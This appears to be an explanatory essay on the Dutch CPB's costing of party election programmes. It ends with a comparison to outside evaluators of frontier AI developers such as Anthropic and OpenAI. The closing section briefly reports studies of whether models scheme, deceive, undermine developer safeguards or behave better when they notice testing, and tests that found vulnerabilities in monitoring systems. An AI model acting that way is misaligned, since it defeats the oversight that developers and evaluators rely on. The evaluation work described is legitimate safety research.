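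The parties moved closer on the budget balance, on spending on the environment and public administration, and on purchasing power for workers, two-earner households and people with low or middle incomes. Bolhuis suggests several reasons that have little to do with better-informed politicians. European rules have limited budget deficits since 1997, and public concern about the climate has grown. On public administration, Bolhuis thinks parties have an electoral reason to include the largest saving the CPB allows, because they regard it as "free money". If so, the CPB's limit stops exaggerated promises but also leads parties to promise the same cut.

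The gap widened on most other subjects, including total spending, defence, education, health care and taxes on income and work. This was partly because GreenLeft, the Socialist Party and the PVV joined with plans well to the left or right of the earlier participants. The addition of such parties can widen the gap even if no party changes position. The financial crisis also divided the parties over how quickly to reduce the deficit. Until then, the three traditional parties had been moving closer together.

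So Bolhuis's result rules out a broad convergence, but not a moderating effect on individual parties. The PVV, for example, might have submitted a more radical package if its figures had not had to add up. Bolhuis's data also contain only totals, so they would not show if two parties that cut health spending by different amounts had chosen the same measures.

The parties agree more about the size of the deficit than about what to spend money on. Before elections, a commission of senior civil servants advises on the budget balance that the next government should aim for. Between 1989 and 2017, the average target of the costed parties followed this advice closely, with a correlation of 0.91, although it was less strict by 0.5% of GDP on average. Costing may contribute to this agreement, since each party has to show how its plans affect the balance. But the commission and the parties all react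 to the state of the economy, so their targets would probably have moved together anyway.

The hope that costing would speed up coalition talks has not come true either. Talks have been about 5% shorter since 1986, but this could be entirely because they have involved fewer parties (2.8 on average, down from 3.6). The final phase now takes almost twice as long. Bolhuis thinks this may be because negotiators argue over more details and reopen their deals when the CPB sends back its calculations.

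### From package to coalition agreement

Bolhuis mainly asked whether parties keep to their costed plans once they negotiate a government. For nine elections from 1986 to 2017, he compared the CPB's costings of the parties' packages with its costing of the coalition agreement that followed. He was partly an insider, having worked for Labour's parliamentary group and the Finance Ministry. He writes in his preface that CPB staff helped him collect and check the data.

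Coalition partners want different things, so he compared the agreement with the average of their packages, weighted by seats. If a party with 40 seats wants to add €6 billion to education and its partner with 20 seats wants to add nothing, the weighted average is €4 billion. An agreement that adds €3 billion is then €1 billion below that average.

For each subject, he reported the correlation between the packages and the agreements, and the average gap between them. The correlation shows whether agreements tended to be high when the packages were high. A value of 1 means they moved together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The gap shows whether agreements were above or below the packages on average. Both are needed, because agreements that always spent exactly €3 billion more than promised would still have a correlation of 1.

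| | Correlation between packages and agreement | Average gap, agreement minus packages (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| Total public spending | 0.95 | +0.39 |
| Social security | Above 0.9 | +0.19 |
| Defence | Above 0.8 | Less than +0.05 |
| Education | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| Taxes on income and work | Above 0.9 | +0.42 |
| Taxes on households, from 2002 | Above 0.8 | +0.52 |
| Taxes on businesses, from 2002 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
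| Budget balance | Above 0.9 | −0.07 |

On most subjects, the packages were a good guide to the direction of the agreement. But governments spent about €3 billion more on average than their parties had promised, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax news site. They paid for it mainly by giving households less tax relief. Nearly all parties promised households a substantial tax cut, but households often got a tax increase instead.

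By contrast, parties usually promised to raise taxes on businesses, but the agreements often lowered them. Excluding 2002, parties promised an average increase of 0.13% of GDP, and the agreements contained an average cut of 0.09%. This result rests on only four elections, so it could easily change with the next few governments. Education was the only area where spending ended up clearly below what parties had promised, although almost all of them had wanted to spend more on it.

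Bolhuis offers several explanations for the gaps. Each coalition partner can veto cuts that would hurt its own voters, and the partners find it easier to give up part of a tax cut than to agree on whose spending to reduce. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, so a government may prefer disappointing taxpayers to taking away a benefit. Some parties may have exaggerated their demands before the election to have something to concede. He did not test these explanations against each other.

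With only nine pairs of costings, the correlations are also rather uncertain. Bolhuis treats values above 0.6 as showing a clear relationship, but with so few observations, a correlation of 0.6 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The correlation for total spending, 0.95, is well above that threshold, but the economy may explain part of it, because parties propose cuts in bad times and extra spending in good times, and they negotiate the agreement only months later. Bolhuis says his method can't establish cause and effect.

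The forecast also affects the agreement. The CPB often updates it during the talks, and negotiators react strongly when the expected budget balance changes. If the balance gets worse, they add cuts or tax rises that were in no party's package, though almost never enough to cover the whole shortfall. If it improves, they drop some of the cuts they had promised. A party that breaks a promise may therefore be responding to new figures from the same bureau that costed the promise.

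A more basic problem is that a coalition agreement can match the weighted average of the parties' promises without keeping any of them. If one party promises to raise spending by €5 billion and an equally large partner promises to cut it by €5 billion, an agreement that leaves spending unchanged matches the average exactly, but neither party's voters get what they were promised.

Studies of individual measures avoid this problem. Bolhuis reports that the CPB found 83% of the measures in the 2012 agreement had already been in the coalition parties' costed plans. In 2017, when the coalition had four parties instead of two, the share was 63%. These percentages don't measure how many of the parties' promises survived, because a coalition could take all its measures from the plans and still discard most of what was in them.

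Robert Thomson instead started with the pledges of four large Dutch parties from 1986 to 1998 and counted how many reached the coalition agreement. When one of these parties entered government, nearly 40% of the pledges that only it had made got into the agreement. The figure was nearly 80% for pledges that at least one coalition partner had also made. Thomson studied the parties' ordinary manifestos and did not compare pledges that the CPB had costed with pledges it had not, so his figures can't show that costing helps a promise survive.

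### The 2026 coalition agreement

The agreement that D66, the VVD and the CDA reached in early 2026 shows how differently campaign promises can fare. The table below compares the effects that the CPB and PBL calculated for the agreement with the CPB's results for the packages of the two larger partners. All figures are differences from the baseline. The CPB updated the baseline between the two costings, so small differences between the columns mean little.

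| | VVD package | D66 package | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public spending in 2030 (€ billion) | −9.8 | +19.0 | +2.7 |
| Defence spending in 2030 (€ billion) | +6.3 | +6.3 | +8.1 |
| Health care spending in 2030 (€ billion) | −9.7 | −7.4 | −7.9 |
| Revenue from taxes and contributions in 2030 (€ billion) | −7.9 | +7.5 | +5.8 |
| Median purchasing power (percentage points a year) | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
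| People in poverty in 2030 (percentage points) | +0.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Government debt in 2060 (% of GDP) | −19 | +1 | +19 |

The promise to spend more on defence survived. Both packages put the Netherlands on a path to the new NATO target in 2035, and the agreement aims for the same target, with €19.3 billion a year in extra spending by then. But costing probably had little to do with this. NATO's members had agreed on the target, so any government that wanted to honour it would have needed a similar amount. The CPB had also calculated the required amount for the parties, so their figures were the same from the start.

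The agreement also kept the slower growth of health care spending. It raises the amount patients must pay themselves each year to €520 by 2030. The packages may have been more useful here, because both parties had already accepted savings of a similar size before the election, so neither could easily accuse the other of wanting to ruin the health service. Even so, their shared wish to save may have mattered more than the CPB's costing.

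The VVD had promised to take €7.9 billion less from taxpayers than in the baseline, but the coalition agreement takes €5.8 billion more. D66 had wanted to shift taxes from work to wealth and profits, but the agreement slightly lowers taxes on wealth and profits and raises those on income and work. For households, most of the increase comes from raising tax thresholds and credits by less than inflation in 2027 and 2028, which the coalition calls a "freedom contribution".

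Much of this fits the pattern in Bolhuis's study, with more spending than the VVD wanted and much less tax relief for workers than either party had promised. Purchasing power does not fit, because in earlier agreements it had on average almost exactly matched the parties' packages. This time both parties promised the typical household faster growth in purchasing power than in the baseline, but the agreement slows it from 0.6% to 0.2% a year.

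The VVD's long-run savings disappeared as well. Its package would have left government debt 19 percentage points of GDP below the baseline in 2060, while the agreement leaves it 19 points above. Defence spending keeps rising until 2035, and the government plans to spend heavily on housing, climate and nitrogen in the 2030s.

Costing made all of this easy to see, though it did not prevent it. Anyone can compare the VVD's €7.9 billion tax cut with the tax rise it later accepted, because the same bureau calculated both in almost the same way. This gives voters better evidence than a manifesto could for holding the party to account at the next election.

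### What happens in the campaign

The CPB reports so many results that every party can find something to like. In 2017, all the participating parties were happy with its findings, according to DutchNews' *Campaign trail* (2017). The politicians in van Liedekerke's account complained that the press magnified some results, forgot others that were just as interesting, and sometimes got results badly wrong. Parties contribute to the selective coverage by picking the figures that suit them.

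Parties use unflattering costing results against their rivals. Jaspers described a television attack on the VVD in which Timmermans cited the CPB's finding that poverty would rise from 2.8% to 3.5% of the population by 2030 under the VVD's plans.

Timmermans's figure of more than 150,000 people was correct, but only in comparison with the baseline, in which poverty would fall to 2.6% by 2030. The VVD's result was 0.9 points higher, or about 160,000 people in a population of 18 million. Compared with 2026, the rise was 0.7 points, or roughly 125,000 people. Few viewers would have known which comparison he meant. Still, the exchange was about an actual consequence of the VVD's plans, and without the costing the party could have denied it.

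It is much harder to tell whether such a result changes votes. The VVD lost two of its 24 seats in that election, but the loss could have had many causes. The agreement it then signed raises poverty by only 0.2 points, but D66 had wanted to reduce poverty, so the figure may reflect an ordinary compromise rather than a reaction to the criticism.

Across the nine elections he studied, Bolhuis found no evidence that parties won extra votes by taking part in the costing. Taking part seemed to limit the risk of losses, and participants had on average a 53% chance of being invited to the coalition talks. This average includes the largest parties, which took part most often and would have been invited anyway, so the costing may have added little. These findings don't measure how voters respond to a good or bad result. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and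 did not hear about the result.

### What parties would have done without costing

Measuring the effect of costing requires knowing what the same parties would have promised without it, which Bos and Teulings admit nobody can observe. They point out that the major Dutch parties had already agreed on drastic budget cuts and economic reforms in the early 1980s, several years before the first costing.

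The same crisis probably led the parties both to adopt austerity and to submit their manifestos to the CPB for costing. The parties had already decided to be careful, and a costing helped them prove it. Comparing Dutch manifestos from before and after 1986 would therefore credit costing with restraint that the parties had adopted for other reasons.

Later elections don't isolate the effect of costing either. The January 2003 election had no costing, but most of the parties had been through one less than a year earlier and could still draw on those plans. Comparing parties with and without a costing in 2023 is also inconclusive. If those without one made less realistic promises, this could be because the CPB had not checked them, or because parties with unrealistic promises avoid costing.

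## How parties write for the model, and what the model leaves out

The CPB publishes its rules and describes its models before each round, so a party can often work out how a measure will score before submitting it. Choosing or adjusting measures to score better is known as gaming. In their review of the 2021 round, Overvest and colleagues argue that gaming does not have to be harmful, because tailoring plans to a model improves them if the model describes the economy well. Gaming does harm when a party exploits something unrealistic in a model, and the CPB tries to prevent this by checking whether measures and results are plausible.

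This defence is convincing only for what the costing measures. Even if the model were perfectly accurate, a party could improve its results by cutting something the CPB doesn't measure, such as the quality of a public service.

### Savings that exist mainly on paper

Bos and Teulings describe several tricks that exploit the date at which the CPB stops counting. Dutch workers pay no income tax on their pension contributions but do pay tax on their pensions later, and some parties have proposed to reverse this. If a worker with a tax rate of 40% puts €1,000 into a pension, under the reversed rule the state collects €400 at once but no tax on the pension decades later. While the CPB looked only at the next four years, a party could use that €400 to pay for other promises. From 2002 the bureau also calculated the long-run effect on the budget, which includes the lost revenue.

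The gap appeared again in 2023, when the CPB had no time to calculate long-run indicators. Several parties wanted to limit the tax relief on pension saving. The CPB counted the extra revenue and warned only in the text that revenue would fall later.

Long-run calculations also gave parties new opportunities to design measures for the model. The CPB accepted a measure with long-run effects only if it also had real effects during the coming term. Bos and Teulings describe a plan, which they don't attribute to any party, to raise the retirement age by one day at the end of the term, just to satisfy this rule, and by five years some twenty years later. Under that rule alone, the party would be credited with much healthier public finances in the long run, though nobody close to retirement would have to work more than a day longer. The CPB therefore also requires a proposal to be "logically defendable".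 This plan fails that test, but a rise of one month a year for 24 years would pass.

The CPB also has to decide which promises about the distant future to believe, since no government can bind its successors. Countries rarely change their retirement rules, so a promise to raise the retirement age gradually is credible. But they set tax rates every year, so the CPB is very reluctant to count a promise to raise a tax in ten years. Bos and Teulings admit that such judgements give the evaluator a lot of discretion and expose it to accusations of playing politics.

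One party proposed to cap the tax deduction for mortgages at €1 million and never raise the cap with inflation. Hardly anyone had a house worth that much, so the party could claim large future savings without upsetting homeowners at the time. If house prices rose by 3% a year, a house worth €400,000 in 2010 would reach €1 million in 2041. The CPB responded by ignoring any further effect of gradual changes after 2040, which removed most of the gain.

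Parties also like to promise savings from better detection of tax and benefit fraud, which cost honest voters nothing. If a party doesn't say what it would do differently, the CPB records no savings. As a compromise, the CPB often let a party spend, say, €300 million on detection and count the same amount as recovered, for no net gain. The 2023 limit on revenue from extra tax inspectors was stricter.

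Some measures stay out of the budget balance for legitimate reasons. In 2025 GroenLinks-PvdA planned cheap loans to housing corporations, capital for a new investment institution and a payment into a housing guarantee fund. Together these would add €16.8 billion to government debt in 2030 without directly affecting the deficit. The CPB lists them separately, but a reader who compares only deficits will miss them.

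Gaming can also make policy more complicated. If a table shows one type of household losing purchasing power, a party can add a tax credit for that group to improve the figure. According to Overvest and colleagues, in 2019 the CPB changed how it presents purchasing power, partly because of this risk. The 2025 edition gives figures only for households as a whole and for five income groups. It mentions other groups in the text if their results differ clearly from the rest.

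### A package that differs from the manifesto

Two weeks before the 2025 election, the television programme Nieuwsuur found that JA21 had told the CPB something quite different from what it was telling voters. DutchNews' *Election watch* (2025) lists four examples.

| Subject | JA21's manifesto | JA21's package |
|---|---|---|
| Tax of about €30 on each flight ticket | Abolish it | Keep it, but cancel a planned increase |
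| Corporate tax rate | 20% | 22% |
| Housing and infrastructure | €12 billion | €500 million |
| Public broadcasting | Keep two channels | Abolish it entirely |

All four differences made the package cheaper for the state than the manifesto, so JA21's budget looked better. The party's leader, Joost Eerdmans, did not deny the differences. He called the costing "a separate project" for which parties had to supply figures, and said voters could easily compare the package with the manifesto.

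JA21 had broken no rule, because the CPB costs only the package. Bos and Teulings defend this practice, arguing that manifestos are too vague to cost and that parties revise their measures during the round, often months after the manifesto is published. These are good reasons for a package to be more detailed than the manifesto or to depart from it on some points, but they don't explain why a party would submit one corporate tax rate and campaign on another.

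The CPB already knew about the problem. Overvest and colleagues wrote in 2022 that parties sometimes submitted measures they did not really support, or left out ones they did. They questioned whether this was serious, since journalists and critical party members could spot the differences, and a party that abandoned its package after the election would damage its reputation. Nieuwsuur did spot the differences in JA21's case, but the party still had its favourable figures and gained eight seats. Eerdmans was right that anyone could make the comparison, but a voter would have to search through long lists of measures to do it. The CPB could make this easier by requiring each party to list the main differences.

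### Education and research as costs

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences has complained that education and research appear in the costings mainly as costs. Several parties and experts told the CPB much the same after the 2021 round. If a party proposes spending an extra €1 billion on universities, its projected deficit grows at once. Any benefit from better-trained workers or new inventions comes years later, and the calculation leaves most of it out.

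The CPB replied in its 2023 edition that such benefits are hard to quantify because they are often indirect or slow to appear. Bos and Teulings note that research suggests very high returns to investment in skills, but that these returns must fall at some point, and nobody knows where. If the bureau applied the return on the first extra billion to every further billion, a party could keep improving its results by doubling or tripling the education budget. Class sizes raise the same problem in reverse. Most research finds that smaller classes cost more than they are worth, which implies that larger classes are a gain, but an evaluator can't reward a party for increasing class sizes without limit, say to 1,000 pupils.

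The bureau tried to quantify these benefits in 2010. It classed education proposals as promising, neutral, unpromising or of unknown effect, and estimated that the VVD's proposals would eventually raise GDP by 4% and the Socialist Party's by 0.25%. A 4% gain is larger than almost anything else a party could achieve in a costing, so a small error in the assumed return would have greatly changed the comparison.

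In 2025 the CPB was more cautious. It used a separate model to estimate how measures on schooling and adult learning would affect human capital (people's knowledge and skills), and published only an arrow for each party showing the direction of the effect. Human capital would increase under GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, Volt and JA21, and decrease under the VVD. The arrows exclude the effects of scientific research. The bureau described each party's research plans in words and, where it could, commented on how effective they were. This partly addresses the Academy's complaint, but the bureau still doesn't count the benefits against the costs in its budget figures.

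Even if the bureau counted all the extra growth, that growth might help a party's long-run budget less than universities would hope. In the calculation, much of public spending is assumed to rise with wages or GDP. If education makes the country more productive, pensions and public-sector pay go up too, and use up much of the additional tax revenue.

### Complaints from left and right

BIJ1 also argues more broadly that costing replaces politics with bookkeeping, and that the calculations leave power with banks and companies because they take the existing system as their starting point. From the other side, *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA* (Bomhoff, 2025) argues that the CPB treats that party too kindly and gives pro-business parties too little credit. Complaints from both sides don't prove that the CPB is neutral, since it could be wrong about different things.

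The CPB replies that it analyses every party with the same models, which makes the results comparable, and that its staff check whether a model suits each measure and correct the outcome where necessary. But using the same models for everyone does not make them neutral. In 2010 the CPB calculated that the VVD's plans would eventually raise employment by 5.75 points, while the Socialist Party's would lower it by 1 point. The gap depends on how the model assumes people respond to taxes and benefits, which left and right dispute. The bureau can reduce this problem by reporting other results next to employment. In the same costing, household purchasing power rose under the Socialist Party's plans and fell under the VVD's.

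The rules can also put parties at a disadvantage. In 2021 measures normally had to be permanent. A party could include a temporary investment only if it was temporary by nature, or as part of an allowance of up to €20 billion that replaced an existing investment fund. Some parties said the CPB applied this too strictly, which favoured cautious parties over those that wanted bigger changes. They also described a party that left out a temporary measure because it thought the rules excluded it, and then found that the CPB had accepted the same measure from a rival. The reviewers said it was hard to tell afterwards whether the CPB had been too strict. Because packages stay secret until publication, a party can't discover such unequal treatment in time to object.

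### Should every party get the same growth trend?

Bomhoff's main objection is that the CPB assumes the same supply side for every party, meaning how much businesses and government can produce, and so gives them all the same growth trend. He says that Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), instead estimates how each election programme would affect business confidence and productivity, and then gives each programme its own trend.

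The comparison with the OBR doesn't work, because the OBR does not cost election programmes. It forecasts the economy under the current government's policies, so it has no separate trend for each party. Bomhoff could still argue that the CPB should examine each party's plans as the OBR examines a government's.

He is also only partly right about the CPB, because the supply side is not identical for every party. All parties start from the same baseline, but the bureau then estimates how each package would change the number of hours people want to work. It enters this estimate into Saffier, together with changes in taxes on labour, benefits and the housing market. In 2025 the bureau estimated that plans by Volt, JA21 and the ChristenUnie to replace most tax credits and allowances would weaken the incentive to work and eventually reduce the hours worked.

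However, Saffier's inputs don't include business confidence, research or skills. The CPB describes the effects on the investment climate only in words. It leaves out regulation, the speed of permits and congestion on the electricity grid, although it calls some of the omitted factors very important. One point in its 2025 text supports Bomhoff. The CPB writes that higher general taxes on companies under GroenLinks-PvdA would be bad for investment, and that JA21 would lower such taxes. But the growth figures don't reflect this judgement.

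Bomhoff gives an example from 2023, when JA21 wanted small firms to pay sick employees for one year instead of two. The CPB recorded €300 million less in costs for employers and €300 million more in benefits. Bomhoff objects that firms would also become more willing to hire older applicants or people in poor health. This is plausible, but to include it the CPB would need to know how many more of these people firms would hire.

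An estimate for a whole programme would be even harder. Bomhoff writes that if growth were 0.3% a year lower under GroenLinks-PvdA, the government would have to find an extra €14 billion over its term. He doesn't explain where the 0.3% comes from. If the CPB gave each party its own trend growth rate, it would have to choose such a number with little evidence, and that number could matter more than most of the party's measures. The CPB is probably right not to do this, but as a result readers can learn little from its growth figures about which party would make the country richer in the long run.

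### New ideas and exact figures

Bos and Teulings warn that their own institution's rules can be "biased against innovative policy proposals". An evaluator sceptical of easy gains may protect small groups who profit from the current system, because it won't count the benefits of a reform that would end their advantage. The CPB declined to assess some parties' plans for more competition in health care because economists had no generally accepted knowledge of the effects, and those parties were furious.

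After the 2021 round, parties complained that the CPB's feasibility test was too strict for some measures, while ministries thought the bureau had sometimes been too generous. Overvest and colleagues reply that without a test, parties could get credit for impossible plans. The test has since become more lenient, and an unusual reform is now more likely to be left out because the CPB lacks time than because it doubts the reform is feasible. Costing large reforms in advance could help, but in 2021 this option created so much work that the bureau decided to limit it.

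Critics also object that exact figures suggest more certainty than the models can provide. The CPB partly agrees, writing in 2023 that the direction and relative size of the differences between parties were more informative than the exact outcomes. Even so, the tables make it easy to rank parties on differences of a tenth of a percentage point.

Arrows avoid this but give readers less information. After the CPB analysed the 2026 coalition agreement, a member of parliament asked whether the single upward arrow for housing meant that the government was doing too little to reach 100,000 new homes a year. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, the bureau replied that the indicator was qualitative and that it could not say how many homes the arrow stood for.

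### From 25 pages to 308

The CPB has responded to many of these objections by covering more subjects. Bos and Teulings see two causes. Parties look for proposals whose benefits the costing includes and whose costs it misses, so the bureau extends the analysis to include those costs. Each party also wants the costing to cover the subject it campaigns on, such as the environment for a green party. The table below shows when some of the main subjects first appeared.

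| Election | New in the costing | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Budget, economy and purchasing power over the coming term | 25 |
| 1989 | Long-run effects on the labour market; health care | 94 |
| 1994 | Environment and mobility | 222 |
| 2002 | Long-run effects on the budget | 228 |
| 2006 | Education and innovation | 218 |
| 2010 | Housing market | 222 |
| 2023 | Poverty | 234 |
| 2025 | Arrow for human capital | 308 |

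The page counts are not fully comparable, because those for 2023 and 2025 include the lists of measures, while the earlier ones exclude annexes. Without the lists, the 2025 edition has 166 pages. The edition for the 2012 election was the longest, at 456 pages, and the CPB has since tried to keep the report shorter.

Some additions were later dropped. The environmental analysis was left out in 2006 for lack of time and returned in 2010. In 2021 the bureau published three indicators of the burden on future generations, but parties, ministries and experts found them hard to interpret. It published none in 2023, when CPB (2023) added poverty, and in 2025 it published a simpler projection of government debt. CPB and PBL (2026) assessed the coalition agreement on much the same indicators as the governing parties' election manifestos.

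The wider scope means more work for everyone. The CPB says it costed 1,457 measures in three months for the 2021 election, 25% more than in the previous round, even though one fewer party took part. People interviewed for the review said the text was really for specialists. A party and an expert also worried that parties new to costing were at a disadvantage to those with long experience. To keep the workload manageable in 2025, the bureau made some calculations less precise, for example by ignoring smaller interactions between measures.

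### What to tell the parties

The more the CPB discloses about its methods, the more easily parties can game them. But Bos and Teulings argue that secrecy would turn the costing into a gamble in which parties guess which proposals score best. Secrecy would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that the results are scientific, since no outsider could reproduce them or show that the bureau had made a mistake.

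The CPB therefore publishes its methods. Before the 2023 round it released sample calculations from its Saffier model. It also publishes studies of policy options, and more than a third of the roughly 550 options in them appeared in the packages for the 2021 election. The studies are meant to help parties find effective measures, but a party can also use them to pick the measures that improve its results for the least money.

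Because parties' packages are secret, a party that thinks of a better policy can take the credit for it, which gives parties a reason to look for one. But secrecy also protects a party that finds a loophole, because its rivals can't point out the loophole until the results are public.

Published rules can't anticipate every trick, so the CPB also relies on judgement, as when it rejects a plan that is not "logically defendable". This means parties can't always predict what it will accept. Sometimes the CPB has to invent a rule during a round, as it did with the 2010 ceilings on budget cuts. Bos and Teulings concede that this is rather arbitrary, and say that the evaluator's credibility then depends on its reputation and on how well it explains the decision.

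## What AI developers already open to outside assessors

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have no common evaluator like the CPB. Each company negotiates its own terms with outside organisations, and those terms changed a lot during 2026. In October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it would give six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. In November, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations. The evaluators write their own reports, but the developer can have confidential information removed before publication.

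### Tests of nearly finished models

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, evaluators often received a model only in its final form, shortly before its public release. Apollo is itself an evaluator and looks for signs that models work against their developers. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported outside tests of models before they reach their final form. For GPT-5, outside teams examined how well the model could work on its own for long periods, whether it schemed or deceived, and how well it could plan laboratory work or attack computer systems.

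Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model is not enough. A company's staff may use the model long before its release, so it could do damage inside the company first. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models and reacts to warning signs, which nobody can learn from the model alone. And a model may notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Government testers also cannot always check the final version. In April 2026, Britain's state AI institute could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

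Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, giving the evaluators access to their most capable internal models. This included the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. METR wrote private reports for the companies as well as a public one, and the companies approved any non-public information that it disclosed.

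METR also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. It lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and another at OpenAI, done with the nonprofit Redwood Research and published in October. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and called on every frontier developer to do the same. The evaluators were to verify that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

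Anthropic had much more control under METR's earlier terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it made no redactions.

Anthropic set out its new approach to independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

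Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its first large assessment with high access, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. METR doesn't seem to need such payments, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Financial independence doesn't satisfy every critic. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. This second objection is more serious for Amodei's comparison, because a bank can't revoke its supervisors' authority.

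### A disagreement about the speed of research

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

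Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, judged that the public version had understated how far progress had accelerated. It calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less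 than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but a reader with only the public report couldn't have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier report by Anthropic, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the same kind of risk. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original.

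METR's own estimate of the acceleration came out on the same day as its review of the August report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

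Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate would not have surprised it. Its main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times, and varying the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate very uncertain.

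### What Anthropic removed

Readers can check only part of what outside assessors see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was removing confidential details that could help other developers go faster.

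METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing it. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

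On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's report may have contributed to the decision, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

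Members of the British parliament then tried to see the missing evidence. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to hand over the unredacted report, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but did not justify keeping it from a committee. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

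### OpenAI's four evaluators

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's commitment on 12 September by promising "employee level" access as well. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that the programme OpenAI announced two months later is much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators, each with its own task.

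METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can examine versions of the model saved during training and records of OpenAI's monitoring, and it can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on another test of the company's monitoring.

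Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the safeguards that developers place on them. The study will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

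The table compares three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| What the evaluator sees | Internal data and documents, interviews with staff, internal tools | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring records, talks with researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, records of earlier training and test runs |
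| What the developer can remove | Confidential information | Confidential information, including evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected its findings | How redactions affected its conclusions | Requests that OpenAI refused, and whether redactions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can't demand a redaction from Apollo just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication.

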